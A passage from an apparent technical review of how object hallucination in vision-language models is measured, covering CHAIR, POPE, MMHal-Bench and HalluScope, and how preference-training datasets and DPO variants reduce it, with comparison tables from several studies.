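| "A bowl of oranges stands on a dining table." | 3 | 0 | 0% | No | 3/10 = 30% |

Both improved captions have a hallucination rate of zero, and only recall shows that the short one also lost half of what the model had got right.

The per-caption version is particularly easy to improve by writing shorter captions. If every mention of an object has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a caption with eight mentions contains an error 34% of the time, and one with three mentions 14% of the time, though the model is equally accurate about each object. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between length and hallucination across the models of 2018, but those models wrote only about nine words per caption. Even in these short captions,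 the false objects tended to come late, at the sixth word on average.

CHAIR is easy to compute and reproducible, and some evidence suggests that it measures something people care about. Rohrbach and colleagues had people rate captions from five models for 500 images. CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a caption resembles human ones, had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings. Adding CHAIR raised the correlation to 0.32, and adding it to two other standard scores raised their correlations by similar amounts. The gains are small, but they suggest that resemblance to human captions doesn't capture everything about accuracy.

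Object HalBench, from the RLHF-V project, also uses COCO's annotations but adds a GPT model to help find the objects mentioned in a response. Its two scores are the share of responses that mention an object not in the image and the share of all object mentions that are false.

AMBER has its own annotations, which cover many more kinds of object than COCO's 80. It includes a CHAIR score, a hallucination rate per response, and a coverage score that works like recall. Another score, "Cog", counts false objects that are on a list of things people would expect to find in the scene. AMBER also has yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations, with separate scores.

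### Asking yes/no questions

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids captions altogether. Its questions have the form "Is there a banana in the image?", and the model has to answer yes or no. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) describe in *RePOPE* how its builders made the usual version. They took 500 COCO images with at least three annotated objects each and wrote six questions per image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects:

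- at random (a giraffe, say, for the picture of the oranges)
- by how common they are in the whole collection (a chair)
- by how often they appear together with the objects in the picture (a banana). This version is called "adversarial".

Each version has 3,000 questions, and the 1,500 whose correct answer is "yes" are the same in all three. The main score is F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects for which it answers "yes". A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 score of 67%, so papers often also report the share of questions that the model answered "yes".

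*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced POPE, gives two reasons to prefer it to CHAIR. The first is that CHAIR scores depend on how the researcher words the request for a caption, while POPE scores are more stable. LLaVA's POPE score was 68.65 with the question "Is there a … in the image?" and 67.58 with "Can you see a … in the image?". The second is that POPE answers agree with models' captions. When two models were asked about the 664 and 1,034 objects they had mentioned in their captions, they answered "yes" for 664 and 961 respectively. This agreement is limited evidence for POPE, because a model that always answers "yes" would agree with its own captions perfectly. A better argument for POPE is that a model can't improve its score by writing less.

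HallusionBench also consists of yes/no questions, but about charts, maps, optical illusions and other pictures. Many questions appear twice, once with the original picture and once with an edited version for which the familiar answer is wrong. Papers usually report the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

### Letting a language model grade the answers

MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues published together with LLaVA-RLHF, has 96 open-ended questions about the attributes, number and position of objects as well as their presence. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a reference answer written by a person and a list of object categories in the image. GPT-4 isn't given the image itself. A grade below 3 counts as a hallucination.

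*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) uses a similar test for long descriptions. GPT-4 compares each sentence with the detailed object descriptions in Visual Genome, and the score is the share of sentences that contain a hallucination. Hallucinations include wrong positions, relations and attributes.

A grader can assess answers of any form, unlike a list of synonyms or a yes/no question, but its judgments can only be as good as the text it works from.

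| Test | Errors it detects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Absent objects from 80 categories in a caption | Other objects; wrong colours, numbers, positions and actions |
| Object HalBench | Absent objects, with a language model to help find them | Wrong colours, numbers, positions and actions |
| AMBER, captions | Absent objects from a longer list; omissions, through the coverage score | Wrong attributes and relations, which are left to its yes/no questions |
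| POPE | Wrong answers about whether an object is present | Attributes and relations; objects that the model invents only in longer texts |
| HallusionBench | Wrong answers about charts, illusions and edited pictures | Errors in free descriptions |
| MMHal-Bench | Many kinds of error, if the reference text reveals them | Errors about anything that the reference text leaves out |

### What people found when they checked the answer keys

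Amirloo and colleagues' 2024 study at Apple, the source of the bowl of oranges example, tries to establish which parts of a preference-training method produce the improvement. Earlier papers couldn't show this, because each had combined a new dataset with its own base model and training procedure. Amirloo and colleagues therefore trained a single model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, on several datasets, mostly with DPO, and cut the datasets to 5,000 pairs each to compare them. The comparison is only useful if the tests can detect differences between the datasets, so they also looked closely at the tests.

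POPE hardly distinguished between the researchers' models. Most scored between 86% and 88%, even when other scores improved. The untrained LLaVA 1.6 models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters scored 86.4%, 86.2% and 87.7%. The researchers checked 100 answers that were marked wrong on POPE and found that the answer key was incorrect or disputable for about 20 of them. In one case, the answer key listed the picture as having no car, which depends on whether a truck counts as a car.

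Neuhaus and Hein later relabelled all 500 images, with two people agreeing on each label. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the questions labelled "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because annotators had overlooked a person in the background.

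These figures explain the plateau. A model that saw everything correctly would agree with the original key on all the correctly labelled questions and some of the ambiguous ones, so its accuracy would be between 85% and 95%, or about 90% if it agreed on half of the ambiguous ones. The best of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had an average F1 score of 90.1% on the original labels. At that level, a higher score may just mean a model makes the same mistakes as COCO's annotators.

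The corrected labels also changed the ranking. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" for 93.5% of the objects originally labelled as present, although at most 90.7% of them were. The larger model had answered "yes" for 83.1%, and many of its correct "no" answers had counted as errors.

This matters for preference training, which may make a model more reluctant to say that an object is present. When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B on RLHF-V, its POPE score fell from 86.4% to 83.9%, although its answers to open questions contained fewer hallucinations by the researchers' preferred measure. Errors in the answer key could account for part of that fall, and regrading the same answers with the corrected labels would show how much.

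Ding and Zhang (2026) did this for another model in *SpecLook*, a paper about faster visual question answering. They looked at 234 apparent POPE errors that Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, made with high confidence and without requesting to zoom in on any part of the image. By the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right and 41 were about ambiguous questions, which leaves 56 actual errors (24%). The share of bad labels is much higher than in the audit by Amirloo and colleagues, probably because these were the cases in which the model was most confident.

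Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with GPT-4's grade in 21 of 96 MMHal-Bench cases. GPT-4 had passed some answers that contained hallucinations, and had marked some correct answers as hallucinations because they gave more detail than the reference answer. For example, if the reference mentions only a bowl and oranges, a model that correctly mentions a cup as well can lose points.

Their remedy, MMHal-Bench-V, keeps the questions and grading instructions but uses GPT-4o as the grader and shows it the image. They report that its grades were closer to human judgement, but give no figure to compare with the 21 out of 96. Changing the grader can change the conclusion about a method. After training on 5,000 pairs from Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling, their model's recall rose from 68.1% to 75.6%. Its MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.95 to 2.61, which looks like a clear increase in hallucination,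 but its MMHal-Bench-V score fell only from 2.75 to 2.71. The grader without the image was probably penalising the additional detail. A grader that sees the image can also hallucinate, since it is itself a vision-language model.

Small differences on these tests may not mean much. In two tables of the same paper, the untrained LLaVA 1.6-7B scores 2.95 and 3.06 on MMHal-Bench. It scores 80.85 and 78.96 on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open questions that the researchers use to measure helpfulness. The paper doesn't explain these differences, but they suggest that a gain of 0.1 on MMHal-Bench or two points on LLaVA-Bench could be due to chance.

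The criticism of CHAIR and Object HalBench rests on examples rather than a count of how often they fail. In one example, Object HalBench catches only some of the errors in a caption that describes a cat in an orange suitcase with a book and a handbag. Amirloo and colleagues concluded that both tests were too noisy and reported only recall. However, a model can raise its recall by listing everything that might plausibly be in the picture. Amirloo and colleagues could omit the hallucination rate because they also used POPE and MMHal-Bench-V.

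### Do the tests still separate current models?

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that no single measure has become standard, and that papers still usually report CHAIR and POPE. Reporting POPE without the corrected labels is hard to justify. On its adversarial version, Ding and Zhang measured nearly the same accuracy for Qwen3-VL-2B (87.6%) as for the much larger DeepEyes-7B without its zoom tool (87.3%). The corrected labels help a little, widening the gap between the best and worst of the 17 models in *RePOPE* from 4.4 points to 6.0. Even so, many of the models are right more than 90% of the time both when the object is present and when it is absent. Neuhaus and Hein recommend also using harder tests such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but more difficult absent objects.

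Object HalBench has a similar problem with scores near zero. Nam and Jeong compared 13 methods for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, not all of which use preference data. The original model mentioned a false object in 51.3% of its responses. Their own method, ViPSy, reduced this to 4.0%, and the next best method reduced it to 5.3%. Object HalBench has 300 images, so the two methods' scores correspond to 12 and 16 responses. A difference of four responses is too small to show which method is better, though the drop from 51.3% is obviously real.

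On HallusionBench, the same 13 methods made little difference or lowered accuracy. The model answered 46.8% of the questions correctly before training with these methods, and between 35.1% and 48.8% afterwards. Learning to remove false objects from captions evidently did not teach it to read charts or notice edited pictures. But the differences between these scores are hard to interpret, because all of them are below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

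HalluScope, a newer test that Khayatan and colleagues published in 2026 with HalluVL-DPO, shows where current small models still fail. It has two sets of 3,000 COCO images, with four questions for each image. The first three ask whether an object is there: one that is present, one unrelated to the scene, and one that would fit the scene but is absent. The fourth assumes that this last object is present. For a picture of a baseball game with no baseball cap, the first three questions ask about a bat, a statue and a cap, and the fourth asks what logo is on the batter's cap. The correct answer to the fourth is that there is no cap.

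These are the percentages of correct answers for the set based on COCO's own object labels:

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Question assumes the absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
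| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL look about equally reliable in the first two columns, but differ by 58 points in the last. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models perceive images well enough, and that their errors come from expectations, especially those in the question. CHAIR, POPE and MMHal-Bench can't distinguish errors caused by expectations from errors caused by poor perception.

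HalluScope may also have some wrong labels. It used an object detector and, in doubtful cases, a vision-language model to confirm that an object was absent. The plausible object is the one most likely to be in the picture unnoticed, and in POPE the adversarial questions had the most ambiguous labels of the three kinds of "no" question. Some of the drop in the third column could therefore come from wrong labels, though they would have to be very common to explain 30 points.

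None of these comparisons includes the largest commercial models. The closest evidence is the CounterCount result mentioned earlier, in which a group of models that included recent commercial ones had low average accuracy on altered pictures. CounterCount tests counting, but the result suggests that high scores on the older tests are due more to easy questions than to hallucination having been solved.

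### Training on what the test measures

CHAIR-DPO uses CHAIR both to choose the preferred response and to test whether training has worked. Compagnoni and colleagues build the pairs with COCO's 80 class names and CHAIR's own list of synonyms, and two of their three tests, CHAIR on COCO images and Object HalBench, also rely on COCO's object annotations. It makes sense to train a model on the kind of error it should stop making, but CHAIR can't detect side effects outside the 80 categories. A model that replaced a false "fork" with a false "napkin" would improve its score, because COCO has no category for napkins.

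Rohrbach and colleagues found that training a model to maximise a score can make it hallucinate more. After ordinary training, one of their captioning models, TopDown, had a CIDEr score of 107.6, and 8.4% of its captions contained a false object. When its developers trained it to maximise CIDEr directly, the score rose to 117.2, but the share of captions with a false object rose to 13.6%. A test that had not been used in training revealed this increase. For the same reason, a method that relies on CHAIR needs a test that covers attributes and relations, and one that relies on GPT-4V's judgement is better tested by people or by an unrelated model.

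Training and test images can also overlap, because LLaVA-RLHF, NLF and POVID all take their images from COCO, as do CHAIR, Object HalBench, POPE and HalluScope. The images used may still be different, but authors have to check them one by one, because COCO's 2017 release moved most of the 2014 validation images into the training set. The 2018 study by Rohrbach and colleagues contains a small example of what overlap can do. They also tested models on an existing division of COCO in which pairs of objects in the test captions never occurred together in the training captions. Hallucination increased for three of four models, including TopDown, where it rose from 8.4% to 11.3% of captions. It decreased only for Neural Baby Talk, whose object detector had seen the test images in training.

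The increase in the other three matters just as much. Even within COCO, models hallucinated more when familiar objects appeared in new combinations. A low score on ordinary COCO photographs is therefore weak evidence of how a model will describe an X-ray or a wiring diagram.

### Why hallucination scores need a helpfulness score beside them

A model can hallucinate less by describing less of an image, and some preference datasets move models in that direction. When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B on the full RLHF-V dataset, its MMHal-Bench-V score improved from 2.75 to 3.26, but its recall fell from 68.1% to 64.3% and its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 80.9 to 70.6. Judged by MMHal-Bench-V alone, the training succeeded, but a user who wants a detailed description might prefer the original model.

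Nam and Jeong found a similar pattern for RLAIF-V. The share of responses with a false object fell from 51.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of visual questions, also fell, from 61.9% to 42.4%. Their own method improved both numbers, so the drop in accuracy isn't inevitable. However, their main comparison includes neither recall nor AMBER's coverage score. The general tests they report use short questions with definite answers, and a model can do well on those while its descriptions get shorter.

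Helpfulness scores are also imperfect, because a language model often does the grading and may give a fluent, detailed answer a high score even when some of the detail is false. Recall is a useful complement because it needs no grader, though it covers only objects on the annotators' list.

Merging the two kinds of score into one requires deciding how many omissions are as bad as one false object. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people who used automatic captions disagreed about this. Some wanted as much information as possible, and others preferred a caption they could trust.

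## Which construction reduces hallucination most when other things are equal?

Published scores don't show which construction reduces hallucination most, because each paper tested its dataset on a different model and in a different way, as Amirloo and colleagues point out. RLHF-V trained Muffin on 1,400 human corrections, using its own variant of DPO. VLFeedback trained Qwen-VL-Chat on more than 80,000 GPT-4V preferences, and POVID trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 17,000 corrupted answers.

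Training settings can matter as much as the preference pairs. Khayatan and colleagues rebuilt Antidote, an earlier dataset for questions that assume an absent object is present, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on it. With the settings from the Antidote paper, the model rejected the false assumption in 39.9% of HalluScope's questions of this kind. After they tuned the number of trainable weights and the number of pairs per training step, it did so in 81.8%.

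Researchers also get different scores for the same method on the same test. After training on POVID, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentions a false object in 48.1% of its Object HalBench responses according to He and colleagues, and in 31.6% according to Nam and Jeong. For TPR, He and colleagues, who developed it, report 4.0%, while Nam and Jeong report 11.0%.

### One model, 5,000 pairs from each dataset

Amirloo and colleagues (2024) removed the largest of these differences by training one model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, with DPO on a random sample of 5,000 pairs from each dataset. They tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and $\beta$, and reported the best result for each dataset. Higher is better in every column.

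| Training pairs | How the pairs are built | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| POVID | Corruption | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V | Correction | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 64.68 |
| VLFeedback | Ranking | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 68.03 |

The best construction depends on the measure. RLHF-V gives the fewest hallucinations in answers to open questions, but it makes the model less helpful and the model mentions fewer of the objects in the picture. POVID gives the best yes/no answers and the most complete descriptions. VLFeedback has the highest helpfulness score.

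Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. POVID and VLFeedback differ by an average of 0.07 points per question on MMHal-Bench-V, or about seven points over all 96 questions, which a few changed grades could produce. RLHF-V leads VLFeedback by 34 points by the same count. RLHF-V's loss of almost nine points on LLaVA-Bench is also much larger than the two-point discrepancy between the paper's own scores for the untrained model.

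Amirloo and colleagues also trained the model on the full datasets. Training on all of VLFeedback, with sixteen times as many examples, raised its LLaVA-Bench score to 90.55, above the 88.35 of the much larger LLaVA 1.6-34B without preference training. But its MMHal-Bench-V score stayed at 2.99 and its POPE score fell to 81.84, so the extra pairs made the model more helpful without further reducing its hallucinations. Training on all 17,000 POVID pairs raised its MMHal-Bench-V score to 3.07, still below its score with 5,000 RLHF-V pairs.

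The comparison leaves out LLaVA-RLHF, in which people ranked the responses. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF and, separately, on 10,000 from VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V ranked them. Neither dataset reduced hallucination much. The share of AMBER captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 33.7% with LLaVA-RLHF and to 34.5% with VLFeedback. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate rose slightly with LLaVA-RLHF, from 54.7% to 58.3%, and fell slightly with VLFeedback, to 49.0%.

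Comparing datasets of equal size still doesn't isolate the effect of the construction method. POVID's prompts come from LLaVA's own instruction data, so the model had already trained on them, while VLFeedback draws on nine sources. RLHF-V is also the only one of Amirloo and colleagues' three datasets in which people found the errors. It could have performed best because people are more careful than GPT-4V, rather than because correction is better than ranking.

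### Changing one part of the pair at a time

To separate these influences, Amirloo and colleagues started from 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and replaced each rejected response with a copy of the chosen one that GPT-4 had edited to add realistic errors. They then varied the prompts and the chosen responses, using 5,000 pairs each time. The last column gives results on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning.

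| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 |
| Ranked rejected responses | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 |
| Corrupted rejected responses | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
| Corrupted, familiar prompts only | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 |
| Corrupted, chosen responses from GPT-4V | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 |
| Corrupted, chosen responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 |

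The second and third rows have the same prompts and chosen responses, so comparing them isolates the effect of the rejected response. Corruption improved scores on both MMHal-Bench-V and LLaVA-Bench. A ranked pair may contrast the styles of two different models, whereas a corrupted pair differs mainly in the errors. But corruption also makes the rejected text much more likely to contain a definite error, as well as more similar to the chosen one, and the experiment can't show which of these helps.

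The effect on hallucination is also less certain than it looks, because the other three corrupted versions score between 2.96 and 3.02 on MMHal-Bench-V, about the same as the ranked pairs. All four corrupted versions do show the gain in helpfulness.

Amirloo and colleagues compared VLFeedback's varied mixture of prompts with prompts that the model had seen in fine-tuning, and concluded that new prompts offer no substantial benefit. That holds for LLaVA-Bench, and familiar prompts did better on POPE. But the MMHal-Bench-V score was 0.37 lower with familiar prompts, a gap as large as RLHF-V's lead over VLFeedback. They suggest that the model trained on familiar prompts wrote longer answers and so had more opportunities to make mistakes, which fits its higher recall (70.4%, against 68.7%). The familiar prompts are also less varied, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from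 that of reduced variety.

The source of the chosen responses made little difference. Those from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained, worked as well as GPT-4V's on MMHal-Bench-V and slightly better on LLaVA-Bench. This is evidence against the idea that preference training works mainly by imitating a stronger model. However, the chosen responses were those that GPT-4V had ranked best for each prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B probably ranked first mostly on easy prompts, so the two training sets may differ in prompt difficulty as well as in which model wrote the chosen responses.

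Amirloo and colleagues also tested two kinds of obvious error and report, without giving figures, that both worked less well than realistic errors. In one version, a less capable language model inserted the errors. In the other, they added a sentence to the rejected response saying that the response was factually incorrect. The added sentence worked less well because a model can reduce the DPO loss by making that sentence less likely, without looking at the picture.

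### The model's own errors against GPT-4V's

Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling gets its errors from the model being trained by hiding most of the image from it. Amirloo and colleagues compared these errors with ones introduced by GPT-4V, using the same 5,000 POVID prompts and chosen responses. This is their cleanest comparison because only the rejected response changes. They also tested a variant that adds noise to the image instead of masking it, and another that combines the GPT-4V errors with POVID's noise method.

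| Source of the rejected response | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| The model, with masked visual tokens | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.58 |
| The model, with a noisy image | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 75.16 |
| GPT-4V, plus POVID's noise method | 88.33 | 2.64 | 80.15 | 69.39 |

The masking method makes the model more helpful and its descriptions more complete without an annotator or a stronger model, so Amirloo and colleagues reasonably call it cost-effective. But on MMHal-Bench-V, their preferred measure of hallucination, it does no better than no preference training (2.75), while training on GPT-4V's errors helps a little. Masking also scores lower when both methods start from VLFeedback's responses, with 2.87 against 3.01 for errors inserted by GPT-4. One possible reason is that some of the masked model's continuations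 are true.

Masking works better than noise. POVID's noise method even made GPT-4V's pairs less effective, although POVID had found that the method improved LLaVA-1.5. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that nonsense phrases like "a blalla meter" are the cause.

### Judging and replacing separate statements

He et al. ran a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 8,000 pairs for each method. They tested several versions of ranking and rewriting, as well as their own method, TPR, which swaps statements about the same topic. The middle column shows the share of Object HalBench responses that mention a false object, so lower is better. The last column shows accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions.

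| Construction | Responses with a false object | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 53.6% | 73.5% |
| Ranking whole responses | 25.5% | 73.5% |
| Ranking responses by their separate claims | 9.7% | 80.9% |
| Rewriting the chosen response only | 11.3% | 79.3% |
| Rewriting both responses | 15.6% | 78.4% |
| TPR, replacing statements in the chosen response only | 6.4% | 76.8% |
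| TPR, replacing statements in both | 5.9% | 82.1% |

Correction (fourth row) works better than ranking whole responses, but only about as well as ranking them by separate claims. Judging claim by claim therefore seems to matter more than editing the response.

Rewriting the rejected response as well made the results worse. He et al. attribute this to a mismatch between an outside model's errors and the trained model's own. That explanation seems to conflict with Amirloo et al.'s finding that GPT-4's errors made better rejected responses than ranking did. However, their ranked responses came from a mixture of other models, so neither version used the trained model's own errors.

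When He and colleagues inserted the best and worst statements without smoothing the text afterwards, 35.5% of responses contained a false object, so awkward wording can undo most of the benefit of correct labels. When they chose the replacement statements at random, the share was 29.7%, close to the result for ranking whole responses and far below the original 53.6%. Random choices should carry little information about which response is more faithful, so some of the improvement on Object HalBench must come from something other than accurate labels, possibly shorter captions, since the test doesn't penalise omissions.

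Nam and Jeong's vision-driven method, ViPSy, adds a different kind of information, a list of objects that the model can use when it writes its captions. To measure the list's effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Nam and Jeong averaged five error scores from Object HalBench and AMBER. The average was 25.24 before training. It fell to 7.14 when a judge picked the best and worst of the model's own captions, and to 3.72 when the model had the list. Ranking alone accounts for 84% of the total reduction. Ranking did much better here than in the comparisons above, probably because the judge was a strong recent model and the captions came from the model in training.

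### Do harder pairs work better?

Amirloo and colleagues' remark about obvious errors suggests that the two responses in a pair should be hard to tell apart. Some evidence comes from the second version of TPR (He and colleagues), in which the later pairs contain errors that are harder to spot. With 20,000 pairs, this barely changed Object HalBench (3.4% of responses with a false object, against 4.0% for the basic version). On RefoMB, a 120-image test from the RLAIF-V project, the harder pairs raised the score by 5.3 points for the existence of objects, 8.3 for attributes, 20.8 for quantities and 35.7 for spatial relations. The original model was weakest on the last two. Judging by the percentages, very few questions concern spatial relations, perhaps only 14, so the 35.7-point gain would amount to five more correct answers. The harder version also builds its later pairs with an already improved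 model, which could explain part of the gain.

Qiu and colleagues left the pairs as they were and changed their weights. They used BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs whose rejected responses contain errors inserted by a language model or produced with a weakened image. For each pair, CLIP measured how much better the chosen response matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measured how much more probable it is. A large gap means an easy pair. The two gaps, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 and then averaged, determine a weight $w$ between 1 (hard) and 2 (easy), which enters the DPO loss:

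$$L = -\log \sigma\big(w\,(r^+ - r^-)\big)$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two terms of the DPO loss, each equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of that response's probability ratio. With $w = 1$, the loss falls to 0.20 when the difference between the terms reaches 1.5. With $w = 2$, a difference of 0.75 is enough, so the model stops learning from an easy pair sooner. When training starts and the difference is zero, the easy pair has twice the influence of the hard one. Once the difference passes about 0.9, the hard pair has more influence.

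The table compares plain and weighted DPO on the same pairs. For the 7B model, the plain version is the one released with BPO, so that comparison is less strict than the other two. GQA tests models on short questions about photographs.

| Model | Training | AMBER captions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| | Plain DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% |
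| | Weighted DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 33.9% | 52.4% | 63.0% |
| | Plain DPO | 45.7% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| | Weighted DPO | 32.2% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 70.4% | 74.8% | 59.6% |
| | Plain DPO | 59.0% | 66.5% | 55.0% |
| | Weighted DPO | 51.8% | 64.1% | 59.2% |

All three models hallucinate less and score higher on GQA with weighted DPO than with plain DPO. Difficulty may not be the whole reason, because the weights average about 1.5, which has a similar effect to raising $\beta$ and so keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Giving every pair a weight of 1.5 would show how much this contributes.

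Qiu and colleagues tested this more directly by sorting the pairs into four equal groups by difficulty and training LLaVA-1.5-7B on each group with plain DPO. Before training, 54.7% of Object HalBench responses contained a false object. When CLIP was used to estimate difficulty, this fell to 41.3% after training on the hardest group, and to 43.0%, 51.0% and 52.7% for the successively easier groups. When LLaVA was used instead, the figures from hardest to easiest were 46.7%, 42.3%, 48.3% and 46.3%, with no clear trend. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the hardest group contains some mislabelled pairs, in which the rejected answer is right. Anyone who selects pairs only for difficulty will tend to collect such mistakes too.

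### What the models lose

Plain DPO on the BPO pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA accuracy from 62.0% to 45.3%. Smaller losses on general tests are common. In the comparison by Amirloo and colleagues, all three datasets lowered the MM-Vet score, from 43.9 to 43.2 with VLFeedback, 43.4 with POVID and 39.7 with RLHF-V. Training on the corrupted VLFeedback pairs that gave the best MMHal-Bench-V score also gave the worst MM-Vet score, 38.0. Amirloo and colleagues suspect the datasets lack the specialised knowledge MM-Vet requires.

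HalluVL-DPO shows a different kind of loss. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, each on 20,000 pairs, mainly to stop them from accepting false assumptions. They tested the models on HalluScope and on CP-Bench, which has 750 questions that mention an object as if it were in the image when it isn't, and 750 that mention an object that is there. The figures are percentages of correct responses.

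| Question | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before → after | Qwen2-VL-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Is this object there? (plausible but absent) | 58.5 → 76.5 | 85.3 → 83.3 |
| Is this object there? (present) | 94.9 → 87.4 | 93.3 → 93.4 |
| Question assumes an absent object | 0.5 → 71.2 | 19.2 → 63.4 |
| Question assumes a present object | 100 → 75.5 | 88.0 → 75.3 |

After training, both models denied or failed to confirm the object in about a quarter of the questions about objects that were present. So part of the improvement comes from the models saying more often that an object is missing. This doesn't explain all of it, because a model that always denied the object would average 50% over the last two rows, whereas LLaVA's average rose from 50% to 73% and Qwen2-VL's from 54% to 69%.

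LLaVA also did worse on general tests. Its score on the perception part of MME, which covers things like colours, posters and landmarks, fell from 1,493 to 1,360, and its MM-Vet score fell from 38.0 to 34.5. Qwen2-VL's scores on both tests hardly changed. However, Nam and Jeong found that after training with ViPSy, LLaVA-1.5-7B made small gains on three general tests, including CV-Bench, where its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 64.4%.

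### Other images, other prompts and newer models

The gain can carry over to a different kind of image. HalluVL-DPO's training images are all artificial, but the share of captions with a false object on real COCO photographs fell from 53% to 12% for LLaVA and from 37.8% to 23.4% for Qwen2-VL. But those photographs show the same sort of everyday scenes as the training images. Khayatan and colleagues found almost no change on HallusionBench, which includes charts and illusions. The score, a sum of three percentages, went from 81.4 to 82.0 for LLaVA and from 151.2 to 152.8 for Qwen2-VL.

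Improvements carry over less well to other prompts. Khayatan and colleagues removed one type of pair at a time from LLaVA's training data and added more of the others to keep the total at 20,000. For most types, removal worsened results mainly on tests with similar questions, but removing pairs with a wrong attribute, such as a red bowl described as blue, worsened results on every test. This suggests that a dataset needs to include the kinds of question users will ask, and that pairs about details may help more than further pairs about missing objects.

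Most of these comparisons use LLaVA-1.5 or LLaVA 1.6, old models with plenty of errors to remove. He et al. also tried TPR on a model from another family, Qwen-VL-2B, where it reduced the share of Object HalBench responses with a false object from 42.4% to 19.5%. Simple ranking by a stronger model reduced it to 36.5%.

Nam and Jeong applied ViPSy to the most recent models in this group of studies. The error score averages the same five measures as before, and the general score averages three tests of visual ability.

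| Model | Error score, before → after | Reduction | General score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.24 → 3.72 | 85% | 39.53 → 43.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.48 → 8.16 | 14% | 64.90 → 66.10 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.66 → 5.84 | 12% | 48.87 → 50.10 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.66 → 6.78 | 22% | 69.07 → 69.77 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.52 → 8.70 | 24% | 57.97 → 59.53 |

Starting with fewer errors doesn't explain why the newer models keep so many of them after training. LLaVA-1.5-7B ends with a lower error score than any of the four newer models, although its general score is still the lowest. Training may make LLaVA's captions much more cautious and change the newer models' captions less. Recall or coverage scores for each model would help to settle this. These models are also small, and InternVL3.5, from 2025, is well behind the best systems of 2026. Nam and Jeong tested only their own method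 on the newer models, so the constructions may rank differently on those models than on LLaVA.

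## Must the responses come from the model being trained?

In several of the comparisons above, pairs worked well when the model being trained had written both responses. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that this is because DPO can hardly learn a chosen response that the starting model would almost never write, however good the response is. If so, developers who use people or GPT-4V to correct captions lose much of the benefit of those corrections, unless they first prepare the model to learn from them.

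### What "on-policy" means

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, and they call data on-policy if the current policy produced it. By that definition, a response becomes off-policy as soon as training changes the model. Yang and colleagues use a looser definition, because fine-tuning changes a language model's probabilities only slightly. For them, a response $y$ to input $x$ is on-policy if

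$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold. It doesn't matter who wrote the response. An annotator's sentence is on-policy if the model might well have written it.

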